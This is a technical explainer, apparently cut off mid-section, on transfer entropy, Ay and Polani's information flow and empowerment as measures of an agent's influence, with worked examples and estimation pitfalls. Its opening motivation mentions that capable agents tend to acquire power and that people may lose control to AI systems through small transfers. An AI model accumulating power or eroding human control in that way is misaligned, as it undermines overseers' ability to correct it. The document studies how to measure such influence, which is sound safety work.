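# Information flow, transfer entropy and empowerment as measures of an agent's influence

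## What it means to measure an agent's influence in bits

Transfer entropy, information flow and empowerment are three quantities from information theory that express, in bits, how much one thing affects another. Researchers apply them to agents, meaning anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a bacterium, a robot, a trading program or a person. Transfer entropy, which Thomas Schreiber proposed in 2000, is the information that one process's past gives about a second process's next state, beyond what the second process's own past gives. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined empowerment in 2005 as the most information that an agent's actions could convey to its later sensor readings. Information flow, which Nihat Ay and Polani introduced in 2006, is the information that passes from a cause to its effect when someone sets the cause from outside.

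All three measures address the practical question of how much of a change in the world is due to an agent. Suppose a robot spends the night in a warehouse and the shelves look different in the morning. The robot moved some boxes and the night staff moved others, but part of what the robot did was a response to the staff. A number for the robot's share has to separate these influences. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives two reasons why AI safety needs such a number. Agents that pursue almost any goal well tend to acquire power, and nobody can recognise that without measuring power. People may also lose control to AI systems through many small transfers that each look unremarkable. Subtracting such a number from an agent's reward might also discourage side effects, which are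 changes that its task did not call for.

### The agent and its surroundings as a causal graph

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe the agent and its world with three variables at each time step $t$: the state of the world $R_t$, the sensor reading $S_t$ and the action $A_t$. The world affects the reading and the reading affects the action. The action, together with the old state of the world, affects the next state, and the cycle repeats:

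$$R_t \to S_t \to A_t \to R_{t+1} \to S_{t+1} \to \cdots \qquad \text{and also} \qquad R_t \to R_{t+1}$$

A diagram like this is a causal graph. Its arrows run from direct causes to their effects, and each variable comes with a probability rule for its value given its direct causes. Every time step has its own copy of the variables, so the loop between agent and world unrolls into a graph without cycles, which the mathematics requires. An agent with memory gets a fourth variable that carries its past from one step to the next. Multiplying the rules together gives the probability of any complete course of events,

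$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid pa_i),$$

where $pa_i$ stands for the values of the direct causes of $x_i$.

Most of the assumptions in such a graph lie in its missing arrows. As the computer scientist Judea Pearl explains in *Causal inference in statistics*, an arrow only allows for an influence, possibly a very weak one, whereas a missing arrow is a claim that there is none. An analyst who forgot to include the night staff in the graph could easily credit the robot with moving boxes that the staff had moved.

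### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

In 1948 the engineer Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, proposed to measure information by the uncertainty that it removes. The entropy of a variable $X$ is the average uncertainty about its value:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin with two heads has 0 bits, and a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has about 0.08 bits. The conditional entropy $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains for someone who knows a second variable $Y$. It is the entropy of $X$ given each value of $Y$, averaged over those values.

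Mutual information is the difference between the two, the average number of bits that knowledge of one variable gives about the other:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y) \log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

If someone watches a fair coin and reports each toss truthfully, the toss and the report share 1 bit. In Shannon's example, a line that garbles one binary symbol in a hundred transmits 0.919 bits per symbol. The figure is below 0.99 because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong. Tossing a fresh coin at the receiving end for each symbol would get half of them right and convey nothing, so the fraction of correct symbols does not measure the information transmitted.

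Mutual information is symmetric, so the report gives as much information about the toss as the toss gives about the report. It doesn't show which of them caused the other, or whether either did.

Conditional mutual information is the same quantity for someone who already knows a third variable $Z$:

$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = \sum_{x,y,z} p(x,y,z) \log_2 \frac{p(x,y \mid z)}{p(x \mid z)\,p(y \mid z)}$$

Knowing a third variable can lower or raise the number of bits one variable gives about another. If two people write down the same fair coin toss, their notes share 1 bit, but for someone who saw the toss, one note adds 0 bits about the other. If $Y$ records whether two fair coins match, the first coin alone gives 0 bits about $Y$, but it gives 1 bit to someone who has seen the second. In *Quantifying Causal Influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) use an equivalent case to argue against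 measures based only on a cause's average effect. Turning over the first coin always changes $Y$, but the share of matches stays at one half.

A channel, in Shannon's sense, is a rule for how likely each output is given each input. Its capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output over all ways of choosing the input:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

A line that reports coin tosses without error has a capacity of 1 bit per toss, even if the coin lands heads 99 times in 100 and the line therefore carries only about 0.08 bits per toss.

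These definitions count distinguishable alternatives and leave out how much the alternatives matter. Shannon set the meaning of messages aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem. An agent that decides at random, with equal odds, whether a lamp is on has 1 bit of influence over the lamp, and so does an agent that decides in the same way whether a dam opens. Mutual information also leaves out the effects of constant action. Shannon remarks that a machine computing the digits of π has zero entropy, because a second machine could produce the same digits elsewhere without any connection between them. Similarly, an agent that presses its button at every step conveys 0 bits through the button, however much each press changes. Low mutual information may therefore mean only that the agent's behaviour hardly varied. Capacity avoids this problem because it does not depend on what the agent happens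 to do.

### Observing and intervening

Intervening on a variable means setting it from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. Pearl writes $do(x)$ for setting $X$ to the value $x$. The intervention removes the arrows into $X$ from the graph and the factor for $X$ from the product of rules, leaving every other factor unchanged. The resulting probability $p(y \mid do(x))$ can differ from the ordinary conditional probability $p(y \mid x)$, usually because $X$ and $Y$ have a common cause, a variable that affects both and so makes them correlated even if neither affects the other.

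Sargsyan (2026), in *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models*, works through the simplest case and gives a computer-checked proof that the two probabilities differ. As a story about an agent it runs like this. A coin $U$ lands heads with probability $p$, somewhere strictly between 0 and 1. An agent watches the coin and presses a button ($X=1$) exactly when it lands heads. A lamp lights ($Y=1$) exactly when the coin lands heads too, because its wire runs to the coin and not to the button. The product of rules is $p(u)\,p(x \mid u)\,p(y \mid u)$. Anyone who watches will find the lamp lit every time the agent presses:

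$$p(Y=1 \mid X=1) = 1$$

Now someone forces the button down regardless of the coin. The factor $p(x \mid u)$ drops out, which leaves

$$p(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) = \sum_u p(u)\, p(Y=1 \mid u) = p$$

Holding the button up also gives $p$. With a fair coin, the button and the lamp share 1 bit of mutual information, the maximum for two binary variables, even though the button has no effect on the lamp.

The two probabilities agree when the background factors behind $X$ are independent of those behind $Y$. This is seldom true for an agent that uses its sensors. In the loop above, $R_t$ affects $R_{t+1}$ directly and also affects the action through the sensor, so it is a common cause of the action and of what happens next. For example, if a robot shuts the windows whenever it senses a storm, shut windows will go with wet streets in its log, even though shutting the windows doesn't wet the streets.

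In *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, Ay and Polani (2006) start from the problem that parts of a system can share information because of a common past, even when none flows between them. They illustrate a remedy with the dye that hydrologists pour into a river. Because the dye does not occur in the river naturally, any trace of it downstream must have come from where they poured it. An action set from outside is similarly independent of the world's earlier states.

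Interventions are difficult, though, because someone must either act on the system or know its rules well enough to calculate the result. Those rules have to cover even combinations of causes that never occur in practice. As Janzing and colleagues note, observation can't reveal the rules for those combinations, even to someone who has the correct causal graph.

### Two choices that separate the measures

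Measuring influence therefore requires choosing between observed and intervened probabilities. In *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, Lizier and Prokopenko (2008) distinguish how much knowing the source helps to predict the destination from how much changing the source would alter the destination. They use transfer entropy to measure the first and information flow to measure the second, and they object that other researchers had confused the two.

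A separate choice is whether to measure actual or potential influence. Suppose the button does work the lamp, and the agent presses it at random about once in a hundred steps. Its actual influence is 0.08 bits per step, because that is all the variation it puts in. Its potential influence is 1 bit, which it would reach by pressing half the time. Janzing and colleagues prefer to measure actual influence, which they call "factual", because capacity can depend on inputs that rarely or never occur, and the effects of such inputs are hard to estimate from sparse data. This is a fair statistical reason, but those inputs matter to someone who wants to know what a bookkeeping program could do with a bank password it has never used.

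Over the same channel, an agent's potential influence is never smaller than its actual influence, because potential influence is the maximum over all candidate behaviours, including the agent's real one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use this fact in their proofs.

| Measure | Probabilities | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer entropy | observed | actual |
| Information flow | intervened | actual |
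| Empowerment | intervened | potential |

In the row for transfer entropy, "actual" means that the number describes behaviour that occurred, whether or not that behaviour had any effect. Information flow is also listed as an actual measure because, in the basic case, Ay and Polani weight each intervention by how often the cause takes that value without intervention. No measure in the table pairs observed probabilities with potential influence, because varying an agent's actions freely already means intervening on them. Salge and colleagues do allow empowerment to be calculated from recorded actions and sensor readings, but only where one can rule out both a common cause and any influence of the readings on the actions.

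### Effects that depend on the agent and effects that it produces

Neither choice settles what "the agent's share" refers to. In *Two Concepts of Causation*, Ned Hall argues that the word "cause" covers two different relations. An effect depends on an event if it would not have happened without that event. An event produces an effect if it helps to bring the effect about. The two usually go together, but in one of Hall's examples, heavy rain in April saves a forest from burning in May, and lightning sets it alight in June. The June fire depends on the rain, because without the rain the forest would already have burned, but the rain did nothing to produce the fire. An event can also produce an effect that does not depend on it, if there is a backup. If a robot switches off an alarm that a colleague would otherwise have switched off a moment later, the robot produces the silence, but the alarm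 would soon have been silent anyway. Philosophers have not agreed on an account that decides between these senses, and *Metaphysics of Causation* (Kistler, 2025) reviews the main theories and finds that none gives a complete analysis. An intervention compares what follows from one action with what follows from another, so it tests dependence. In the alarm case, if the colleague is fully reliable, it gives 0 bits for the robot after the time when the colleague would have acted.

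## Estimating influence from observed behaviour with transfer entropy

Researchers can estimate transfer entropy using only a record of what an agent did and what happened around it. They do not need to intervene or draw a causal graph, so they often use it to study brains and financial markets, where experiments are hard to run.

Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, wanted a replacement for mutual information between time series, because it has no direction. Shifting one series in time supplies a direction only in a makeshift way, because two series with a common history or a common input can share bits at many delays. Schreiber instead compared two predictions of a target's next state, one from the target's own past and one that also uses the past of a source. For a source $X$ and a target $Y$,

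$$T_{X \to Y} = \sum p\left(y_{t+1}, y_t^{(k)}, x_t^{(l)}\right) \log_2 \frac{p\left(y_{t+1} \mid y_t^{(k)}, x_t^{(l)}\right)}{p\left(y_{t+1} \mid y_t^{(k)}\right)}$$

Here $y_{t+1}$ is the target's next state, and $y_t^{(k)}$ and $x_t^{(l)}$ are the recent histories of the target and the source up to the present, with history lengths $k$ and $l$. The fraction compares the probability of the next state given both histories with its probability given only the target's. If the source's history adds no information, the two probabilities are equal and the logarithm is 0. The sum averages the logarithm over the joint distribution of these states, which gives the conditional mutual information $I(Y_{t+1}; X_t^{(l)} \mid Y_t^{(k)})$.

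Suppose an agent presses a button with probability 1/2 at each step, and a lamp lights one step after each press. The lamp's past doesn't help predict its next state, but the button determines it, so the transfer entropy is 1 bit per step from button to lamp and 0 bits from lamp to button. No agent could transfer more than 1 bit per step to this two-state lamp, because the maximum for a target with $b$ states is $\log_2 b$ bits.

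Transfer entropy conditions on the target's own past because information from that past can return to the target through the source, as Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya (2008) explain in *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems*. If a clerk writes down whether a lamp is on, and the lamp tends to stay on or off, the clerk's notes help to predict the lamp's next state. All of that information came from the lamp, and conditioning on the lamp's past removes it.

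Schreiber tested transfer entropy on a simulated chain of 100 units, each taking input from its neighbour on one side only. Transfer entropy against the direction of influence stayed consistent with zero at every coupling strength, while time-shifted mutual information was often above zero in both directions.

Comparing two predictions goes back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. The economist Clive Granger turned the idea into a statistical test in 1969, now known as Granger causality. *Measuring Causality* (Kathpalia and Nagaraj, 2019) describes how the test fits one linear prediction of the target from its own past, fits another that adds the source's past, and takes the logarithm of the ratio of their error variances. Transfer entropy makes the same comparison without assuming a linear relation, so *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) treats it as a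 nonlinear version of Granger's test. Kathpalia and Nagaraj class both as measures of association because neither involves an intervention.

Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990 for communication channels with feedback, is essentially a sum of transfer entropies over time. *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus* (Raginsky, 2011) generalises it and connects it to interventions. There, the directed information from an outcome $Y$ to an action $X$ is the average gap, in bits, between $p(y \mid x)$ and $p(y \mid do(x))$. It is zero when observing the action and forcing it lead to the same prediction of the outcome. If two variables have a common cause and no effect on each other, the directed information in each direction equals their full mutual information, so a positive value does not show that either affects the other.

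### Choosing the series, the histories and the test

For an agent, the source is usually its actions and the target is some part of the world. Lizier and Prokopenko advise using only sources that could affect the target directly, because a series that could not may still predict the target if it is correlated with one that does. Some analysts compute transfer entropy in both directions and use the sign of the difference to infer which process drives the other. But the difference does not show how large the two values are, and it is 0 for two processes that influence each other equally, however strongly.

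Schreiber suggests setting $l$ equal to $k$ or to 1, and usually prefers 1 because it is easier to compute. Long histories need a lot of data. With two binary series and both lengths at 1, the analyst must estimate the probabilities of 8 combinations, and with both at 5 there are 2,048. According to *Information-theoretic analysis of the directional influence between cellular processes* (2017), this growth rules out large values of $k$ and $l$ in practice.

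An estimator then turns the record into probabilities. For series with few states, it is enough to count how often each combination occurs. In a short record, chance makes independent series look slightly dependent, so analysts usually apply a correction. Continuous measurements need either bins or a method that counts how many recorded points lie near each other. Schreiber counted nearby points in a recording of a sleeping patient's heart and breathing rates. The estimates fell to zero when the distance that counted as "near" became very small, because too few points lay that close together.

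Even a corrected estimate is rarely exactly zero, so the last step is a significance test. The most common is a permutation test, in which the analyst repeatedly shuffles the source series and recomputes transfer entropy. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use 200 shuffles and flag a pair of series when at most 9 of the shuffled values match or exceed the real one, which should happen by chance about 5% of the time. They recommend reporting the time lags, conditioning variables, effect size and plausible common causes with any published transfer entropy.

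### Apparent and complete transfer entropy

Lizier and colleagues call the quantity defined above the apparent transfer entropy, because it ignores everything except the source and the target. The complete form also conditions on the target's other direct causes, here written $V$:

$$T^{c}_{X \to Y} = I\left(Y_{t+1}; X_t \mid Y_t^{(k)}, V_t\right)$$

Conditional transfer entropy, also called causation entropy, conditions on any chosen set of further series. It differs from apparent transfer entropy when, for example, a robot loads a conveyor belt and the belt fills a shelf. The apparent transfer entropy from robot to shelf is positive, but conditioning on the belt reduces it to 0 bits because the robot affects the shelf only through the belt. That is the correct figure for direct influence, but an analyst who wants to measure the robot's total influence on the shelf should not condition on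 the belt.

History length can matter as much as the choice of form. Suppose the agent presses its button in a fixed cycle of two steps on and two steps off, and the lamp copies the button one step later. With $k=1$, a lit lamp is equally likely to stay lit or go out, and the button determines which, so the transfer entropy is 1 bit. With $k=2$, the lamp's last two states already determine the next one, so the transfer entropy is 0 bits, even though the button still controls the lamp at every step. Schreiber's chain behaved similarly at one coupling strength, where it settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps. Neighbouring units shared 1 bit of mutual information but transferred none. Schreiber counted this as a success, since a repeating pattern produces no new information to pass on. It is a drawback when measuring what an agent affects, because transfer entropy can be zero for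 an agent that influences its surroundings by following a routine.

Lizier and Prokopenko recommend a long history for studying prediction. To approximate causal effect, they use complete transfer entropy and include only those past states of the target that directly affect its next state. In their experiment on a cellular automaton, this came close to information flow. They hold that apparent transfer entropy cannot separate correlation from effect. A published transfer entropy value is hard to interpret unless its history lengths and conditioning variables are also reported.

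The complete form also requires a list of the target's causes, which is often what the analyst is trying to find. Lizier and Prokopenko propose building this list by repeatedly adding the source whose transfer entropy is most significant given the sources already chosen.

### Causes that act jointly

*Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2016) presents two small systems that expose problems with these quantities. Both use the exclusive-or operation, written $\oplus$, which gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match.

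In the first system, $X_t$ is a fresh fair coin toss at every step, $Y_0$ is another, and

$$Y_t = X_{t-1} \oplus Y_{t-1}$$

In this example, an agent presses a button half the time, and each press toggles a lamp. The lamp's past alone gives 0 bits about its next state, and the presses alone also give 0 bits to someone who does not know how the lamp started. Together they determine the next state completely, so the transfer entropy from button to lamp is 1 bit. But for someone who already knows the presses, the lamp's past adds 1 bit, so the same bit could be assigned to the lamp instead. James and colleagues conclude that the bit belongs to the two series jointly, and that transfer entropy wrongly assigns it to the presses.

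How serious this is depends on what the number is used for. The agent decides at every step whether the lamp changes, so 1 bit is a sensible measure of its influence. But the number doesn't work as a share of responsibility, because the button and the lamp's past would each get 1 bit when the total is only 1 bit.

The second system has two independent coin-tossing sources and a separate target:

$$Z_t = X_{t-1} \oplus Y_{t-1}$$

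For a staircase light with a switch on each floor, the apparent transfer entropy from either switch to the light is 0 bits, although both control it. Conditioning on the other switch raises each value to 1 bit, so the switches are again credited with a total of 2 bits when the light carries only 1. The step-by-step method of finding causes would fail at its first step, since neither switch looks significant until the analyst has included the other.

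As in the earlier example of the two matching coins, conditioning raises the value here, which it could not do if it merely subtracted the other variable's influence. James and colleagues explain the increase with partial information decomposition, which splits the information that two inputs give about an output into four parts:

$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

$R$ is redundant information, which either input provides alone. $U_1$ and $U_2$ are unique to one input each. $S$ is synergistic and available only to someone who knows both. One input by itself gives $I(X_1;Y) = R + U_1$. Once the other is known, it gives

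$$I(X_1;Y \mid X_2) = U_1 + S$$

Conditioning thus removes the redundant part and adds the synergistic part. In transfer entropy, $X_2$ is the target's own past, so transfer entropy is the sum of the information unique to the source and the information that the source and the target's past provide only together. In both exclusive-or systems, the whole bit is synergistic.

Redundancy causes the opposite error. If two robots always press their buttons together and either button would light the lamp, each robot's apparent transfer entropy is 1 bit and its complete transfer entropy is 0 bits. An analyst relying on the complete form would report that neither robot affects the lamp.

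James and colleagues suggest that the unique part alone might serve as a measure of information flow, but researchers have not agreed on how to calculate it, so it is not yet a practical measure. James and colleagues also suspect that Ay and Polani's information flow confuses individual with joint influence, as transfer entropy does.

### Hidden causes and missing combinations

A small change to the earlier example of the coin, the button and the lamp shows how an unrecorded common cause can look like influence. The agent still presses exactly when the coin lands heads, and the lamp, wired to the coin, now lights one step later. The transfer entropy from button to lamp is 1 bit, although the button does nothing. The same problem may affect Schreiber's data from a sleeping patient, where transfer entropy was larger from heart rate to breathing than in reverse. This fitted the observation that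 the patient's bursts of breathing seemed to start when the heart rate crossed a threshold, but Schreiber acknowledged that both could have been responding to an outside trigger.

When the common cause is on record, the analyst can condition on it. Raginsky shows that someone who observes all the direct causes of an action can work out its effects without an experiment. An artificial agent's log may include all these causes, because it may hold everything the agent sensed and remembered, but the method also needs the action to vary while its causes stay the same. In the example, the coin determines whether the agent presses the button, so the transfer entropy conditional on the coin is 0 bits. That is correct if the lamp is wired to the coin, but the result would also be 0 bits if the lamp were wired to the button. If an agent always responds to the same inputs in the same way, the analyst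 cannot tell the two wirings apart from the record.

Rare combinations of events cause a similar failure. Lizier and Prokopenko give the example of a house where a short circuit starts a fire only if there is flammable material nearby, and where an overturned stove can also start one. If the record never contains a short circuit near such material without another trigger present, even the complete transfer entropy cannot reveal that short circuits cause fires.

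### Continuous systems without noise

Transfer entropy also fails when a fixed rule computes continuous quantities, as in a physics simulator without random noise. Schreiber noted in the original paper that it diverges under deterministic coupling. Bian and Bollt (2025) prove more generally, in *The problem of infinite information flow*, that transfer entropy in such systems is zero unless the target's next state depends on the source. If the next state does depend on the source, and the target's present state leaves a continuous range of outcomes possible, transfer entropy is infinite because the source then fixes infinitely many digits of the outcome.

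Bian and Bollt compare two rules for combining a source state $u$ and a target state $v$, both between 0 and 1. One rule keeps the fractional part of $u+v$ and the other keeps the fractional part of $100(u+v)$. The transfer entropy is infinite for both, but someone who knows $u$ and $v$ to a precision of 0.01 can locate the result within 0.02 under the first rule and not at all under the second.

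In practice the analyst gets a finite number because the data are finite. Adding noise to the rule makes the true value finite too, but Bian and Bollt show that for rules that multiply a number by $d$ and keep the fractional part, this value depends only on the amount of noise and not on $d$, so it can't distinguish between these rules. They propose dividing the range into equal bins instead. With 300 bins and evenly spread inputs, such a rule conveys $\log_2(300/d)$ bits, which is about 7.2 bits for $d=2$ and 4.9 bits for $d=10$. This ranks the rules sensibly, but the values grow with the number of bins, so they are comparable only when the bins are the same. Their formula for more general rules is a conjecture with numerical support.

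### Agents that are still learning

Standard estimators pool observations from the whole record, which assumes that the record is stationary, meaning its statistics do not change over time. This assumption fails for agents in training. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, the agent typically starts by trying actions at random and explores less as training goes on.

Papadopoulos and Psannis tested what this does to transfer entropy on pairs of agents that could not have influenced each other. They trained simple learning programs for 12,000 rounds in two games. One was a social dilemma in which players choose whether to contribute to a common good, and the other was a coordination game in which the payoff depends on how many players arrive together. They then paired the action series of agents from separate runs, which gave 20 ordered pairs per game in each of 100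 repetitions. A sound test at the 5% level should have flagged about 100 of the 2,000 pairs in each game. The permutation test flagged all 2,000 in the social dilemma and 1,999 in the coordination game.

The reason is a common cause that does not belong to any one agent, the stage of training. In the social dilemma, the learners contributed often in the early rounds and almost never in the late ones. A contribution by one learner therefore suggests that the round was early, when any other learner was also likely to contribute. Shuffling the source scatters its contributions over the whole run and removes this information, so the real series predicts better than its shuffled copies. Papadopoulos and Psannis got the same result without any agents, using series of coin tosses whose bias drifted. When they held the bias constant at the same average, the rate fell to 5.8%.

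Several obvious fixes failed. Shifting the source in time instead of shuffling it left the rates at 100% and 98.2%. Giving each learner its own exploration schedule did not help, and neither did conditioning on one or two further learners. Ignoring small values did not work either, because a cutoff high enough to remove every false link would also have removed 21.7% of the real ones. Even with exploration held constant from the start, the test flagged 23.5% of pairs, and 44% when the learners were neural networks, presumably because learning itself makes behaviour drift.

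Three treatments worked at least in part. The first discards the first 8,000 rounds, after which the exploration rate no longer changes. The second divides the run into 32 blocks and shuffles the source only within each block, so that the shuffled copies keep the slow drift. The third uses the same shuffling and also conditions transfer entropy on the block. The table gives the share of unconnected pairs that Papadopoulos and Psannis found were still flagged after each treatment. A correct test would flag about 5%.

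| Treatment | Social dilemma, one learner per run | Social dilemma, four learners | Coordination game, four learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard early rounds | 3.05% | 8.20% | 11.80% |
| Shuffle within blocks | 5.25% | 9.80% | 5.50% |
| Condition on the block | 5.05% | 20.25% | 8.55% |

Papadopoulos and Psannis recommend shuffling within blocks, though no treatment reached 5% with four learners in the social dilemma. The method also works only when drift is slow compared with the length of a block. Its error rate rose to 31.75% when they made the behaviour of artificial series change quickly.

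A test that seldom flags anything would also do well on unconnected pairs, so they added real links of known strength by making one agent sometimes copy another's previous action. With copying in 4% of rounds of the social dilemma, shuffling within blocks detected 82.5% of the links, conditioning detected 58%, and discarding early rounds detected 48.5%. The untreated test flagged every pair, linked or not. When the influence changed slowly over the run, discarding early rounds detected 57.5% of links and shuffling within blocks detected 43.2%, because the shuffled copies preserve slow influence along with slow drift. With copying in 2% of rounds, or about 0.0004 bits per step, all three treatments missed more than half of the links, so a negative result from a run of this length does not rule out a weak influence.

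## Measuring influence by intervention with Ay and Polani's information flow

To measure Ay and Polani's information flow, the analyst injects noise that is independent of everything else in the system and calculates how many bits the noise shares with a later variable. The idea is the same as pressing a button at random and watching a lamp to find out whether the button controls it. Ay and Polani illustrate this idea with a comparison to dye in a river.

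Unlike amounts of water, amounts of information do not add up, so although a little dye shows how much water flows, adding a little noise to a running system does not show how much information flows when nobody disturbs it. Ay and Polani therefore override the source completely. They use the causal graph to work out what would follow from each value of the source, and weight the values by how often they occur naturally.

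### The definition and a worked example

For a source $X$ and a target $Y$, the information flow is

$$I(X \to Y) = \sum_x p(x) \sum_y p(y \mid do(x)) \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid do(x))}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\, p(y \mid do(x'))}$$

This is the formula for mutual information with $p(y \mid do(x))$ in place of $p(y \mid x)$. The top of the fraction is the probability of an outcome when someone sets the source to $x$. The bottom is its probability when someone sets the source at random, choosing each value with its natural frequency. If no setting of $X$ changes the probabilities for $Y$, the two probabilities are equal and the flow is 0 bits. Ay and Polani then call $Y$ causally independent of $X$. Unlike mutual information, the flow has a direction, so if $X$ affects $Y$ but $Y$ does not affect $X$, the flow from $Y$ to $X$ is 0 bits.

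Take again the agent that presses its button exactly when a fair coin lands heads, but suppose that the lamp is now wired to the button as well as the coin, so that it lights if the button is down, if the coin lands heads, or both. The button and the lamp always agree, so they share 1 bit of mutual information. The information flow takes four steps to compute:

1. Replace the observed probabilities by interventional ones. If someone holds the button down, the lamp is always lit. If someone holds it up, the lamp lights only when the coin lands heads, which has probability 1/2.
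2. Choose the input distribution. The agent presses half the time, so each setting gets a weight of 1/2.
3. Choose which other variables to hold fixed. In this example there are none.
4. Average. Under random presses the lamp would be lit 3/4 of the time. Holding the button down contributes $\log_2 \frac{1}{3/4} \approx 0.415$ bits, and holding it up contributes $\frac12 \log_2 \frac{1/2}{3/4} + \frac12 \log_2 \frac{1/2}{1/4} \approx 0.208$ bits. The average is about 0.31 bits.

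The flow is smaller than the mutual information because the coin would often have lit the lamp anyway.

Schamberg, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, call each of the two contributions in the last step the specific total effect of a value, and prove that the average of these effects is the information flow. They interpret a specific total effect as how much forcing the value would change the course of nature for the target.

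### Choosing the input distribution

Ay and Polani weight each action by how often the agent takes it, so the flow depends on the agent's behavior as well as on the effects of its actions. If an agent pressed the same button only once in a hundred steps, the flow would be about 0.01 bits.

Schamberg and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a lottery. Winning changes a person's spending a great deal, but so few people win that the flow from the lottery to spending is close to zero. With one winner in ten million, it cannot exceed 0.000003 bits. But the specific effect of winning could be as high as 23 bits if winners spend in a way nobody else does. An analyst worried about rare, drastic actions should therefore report the effects of individual actions along with the average.

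The analyst can also give every value of the source the same weight. The result is effective information, which *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) describes as depending only on the causal mechanism. For the lamp, it stays at 0.31 bits however seldom the agent presses. But the result depends on how the analyst lists the actions. Counting left-hand and right-hand presses as separate actions would raise the weight of pressing from 1/2 to 2/3. Taking the maximum over all input distributions avoids both problems and turns the flow into a capacity, as in empowerment.

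Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain*, leave the choice to the analyst, who must state the probability of each intervention. Their measure, which *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023) introduced, differs from information flow in another way too. It is the entropy of the target in the undisturbed system minus its average entropy after someone sets the source:

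$$I_c = H(Y) - \sum_x p'(x)\, H(Y \mid do(x))$$

Here $p'(x)$ is the probability the analyst chooses for setting the source to $x$. With equal probabilities, the lamp gives $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ bits. This is more than the flow because the undisturbed lamp has an entropy of 1 bit, compared with 0.81 bits under random presses.

Causal information gain can also be negative. Suppose a robot always sets one switch of the staircase light to match the switch that a person sets. The light comes on only when the switches differ, so it is never on and its entropy is 0 bits. Overriding the robot's choice with a fixed setting makes the light depend only on the person. If the person's choice is a coin toss, the light's entropy rises to 1 bit and the gain is −1 bit. Simoes and colleagues intend the measure for control, meaning how much certainty about the target someone gains by setting the source. A negative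 value makes sense for that purpose, but it would be odd for a measure of how much influence an agent has.

### Choosing what to hold fixed

With nothing held fixed, the flow covers every route from source to target. An analyst who wants to exclude some routes can hold other variables fixed by intervention, which Ay and Polani call imposing them. For an imposed set of variables $S$,

$$I(X \to Y \mid do(S)) = \sum_s p(s) \sum_x p(x \mid do(s)) \sum_y p(y \mid do(x,s)) \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid do(x,s))}{\sum_{x'} p(x' \mid do(s))\, p(y \mid do(x',s))}$$

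The analyst sets $S$ to a value $s$, computes the flow from $X$ to $Y$ under that setting, and averages the results over the values of $S$, weighted by how often each occurs naturally. Within each setting, the analyst weights each value $x$ of the source by $p(x \mid do(s))$, because setting $S$ may change what $X$ does.

Suppose an agent sends two independent fair bits to a machine, one directly and one through a colleague who passes it on. The flow from agent to machine is 2 bits, but imposing the colleague's message reduces it to 1 bit because only the direct route remains. Imposing every variable other than the source and the target always leaves just the direct effect. Lizier and Prokopenko note that it is enough to impose the target's other direct causes, including any of its own past states that affect it directly.

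In the loop between an agent and its world, the analyst can impose the world's present state and measure what the agent's action contributes in that state. If the agent has no memory, each action is weighted by the probability that the agent chooses it in that state. The result therefore depends on how random the agent's choices are, and it is zero if the agent is deterministic.

Imposing a variable can also raise the flow. In Ay and Polani's diamond graph, $W$ is a fair coin toss, $X$ and $Y$ each copy it, and $Z$ is 1 if $X$ and $Y$ differ:

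$$W \to X \to Z \qquad \text{and} \qquad W \to Y \to Z$$

Since $X$ and $Y$ never differ, $Z$ is always 0. Setting $W$ does not change this, so the flow from $W$ to $Z$ is 0 bits. The conditional mutual information $I(W;Z \mid Y)$ is also 0 bits, because $Z$ is constant. However, holding $Y$ at 0 makes $Z$ equal to $X$, which copies $W$, and holding $Y$ at 1 makes $Z$ the opposite of $W$. In both cases $W$ determines $Z$, so the flow with $Y$ imposed is 1 bit.

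Both figures are correct, but they measure different effects. Schamberg and colleagues discuss a contraceptive pill that may raise the risk of thrombosis directly while lowering it by preventing pregnancy, which can itself cause thrombosis. If the two effects cancelled exactly, the pill would have a direct effect but no total effect. Likewise, if a robot opened a window whenever it turned on a heater, someone who wanted to know whether the robot changed the temperature should let the window vary with the robot's action, while someone testing the heater should impose the window's position.

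Ay and Polani use the same graph to show that observation cannot always replace intervention. $X$ and $Y$ again copy the coin toss $W$, but $Z$ now follows one of two mechanisms. In the first, $Z$ copies $X$. In the second, $Z$ copies $X$ when $X$ and $Y$ agree and is a fresh coin toss when they differ. Without intervention, $X$ and $Y$ always agree, so the two mechanisms produce the same data, and $I(X;Z \mid Y)$ is 0 bits under both.

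The flow from $X$ to $Z$ with $Y$ imposed is 1 bit under the first mechanism, since $Z$ follows $X$ whatever $Y$ is. Under the second, with $Y$ held at 0, $Z$ is certain when $X=0$ and equally likely to be 0 or 1 when $X=1$. The lamp had the same pattern, so the flow is again $\frac34 \log_2 \frac43 \approx 0.31$ bits. No measure computed from the data alone could distinguish the two mechanisms.

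### What a zero or positive flow implies

Ay and Polani prove that every directed path from a source $A$ to a target $B$ passes through a set $S$ if and only if, for every choice of probability rules for the graph's variables, $B$ is causally independent of $A$ when $S$ is imposed.

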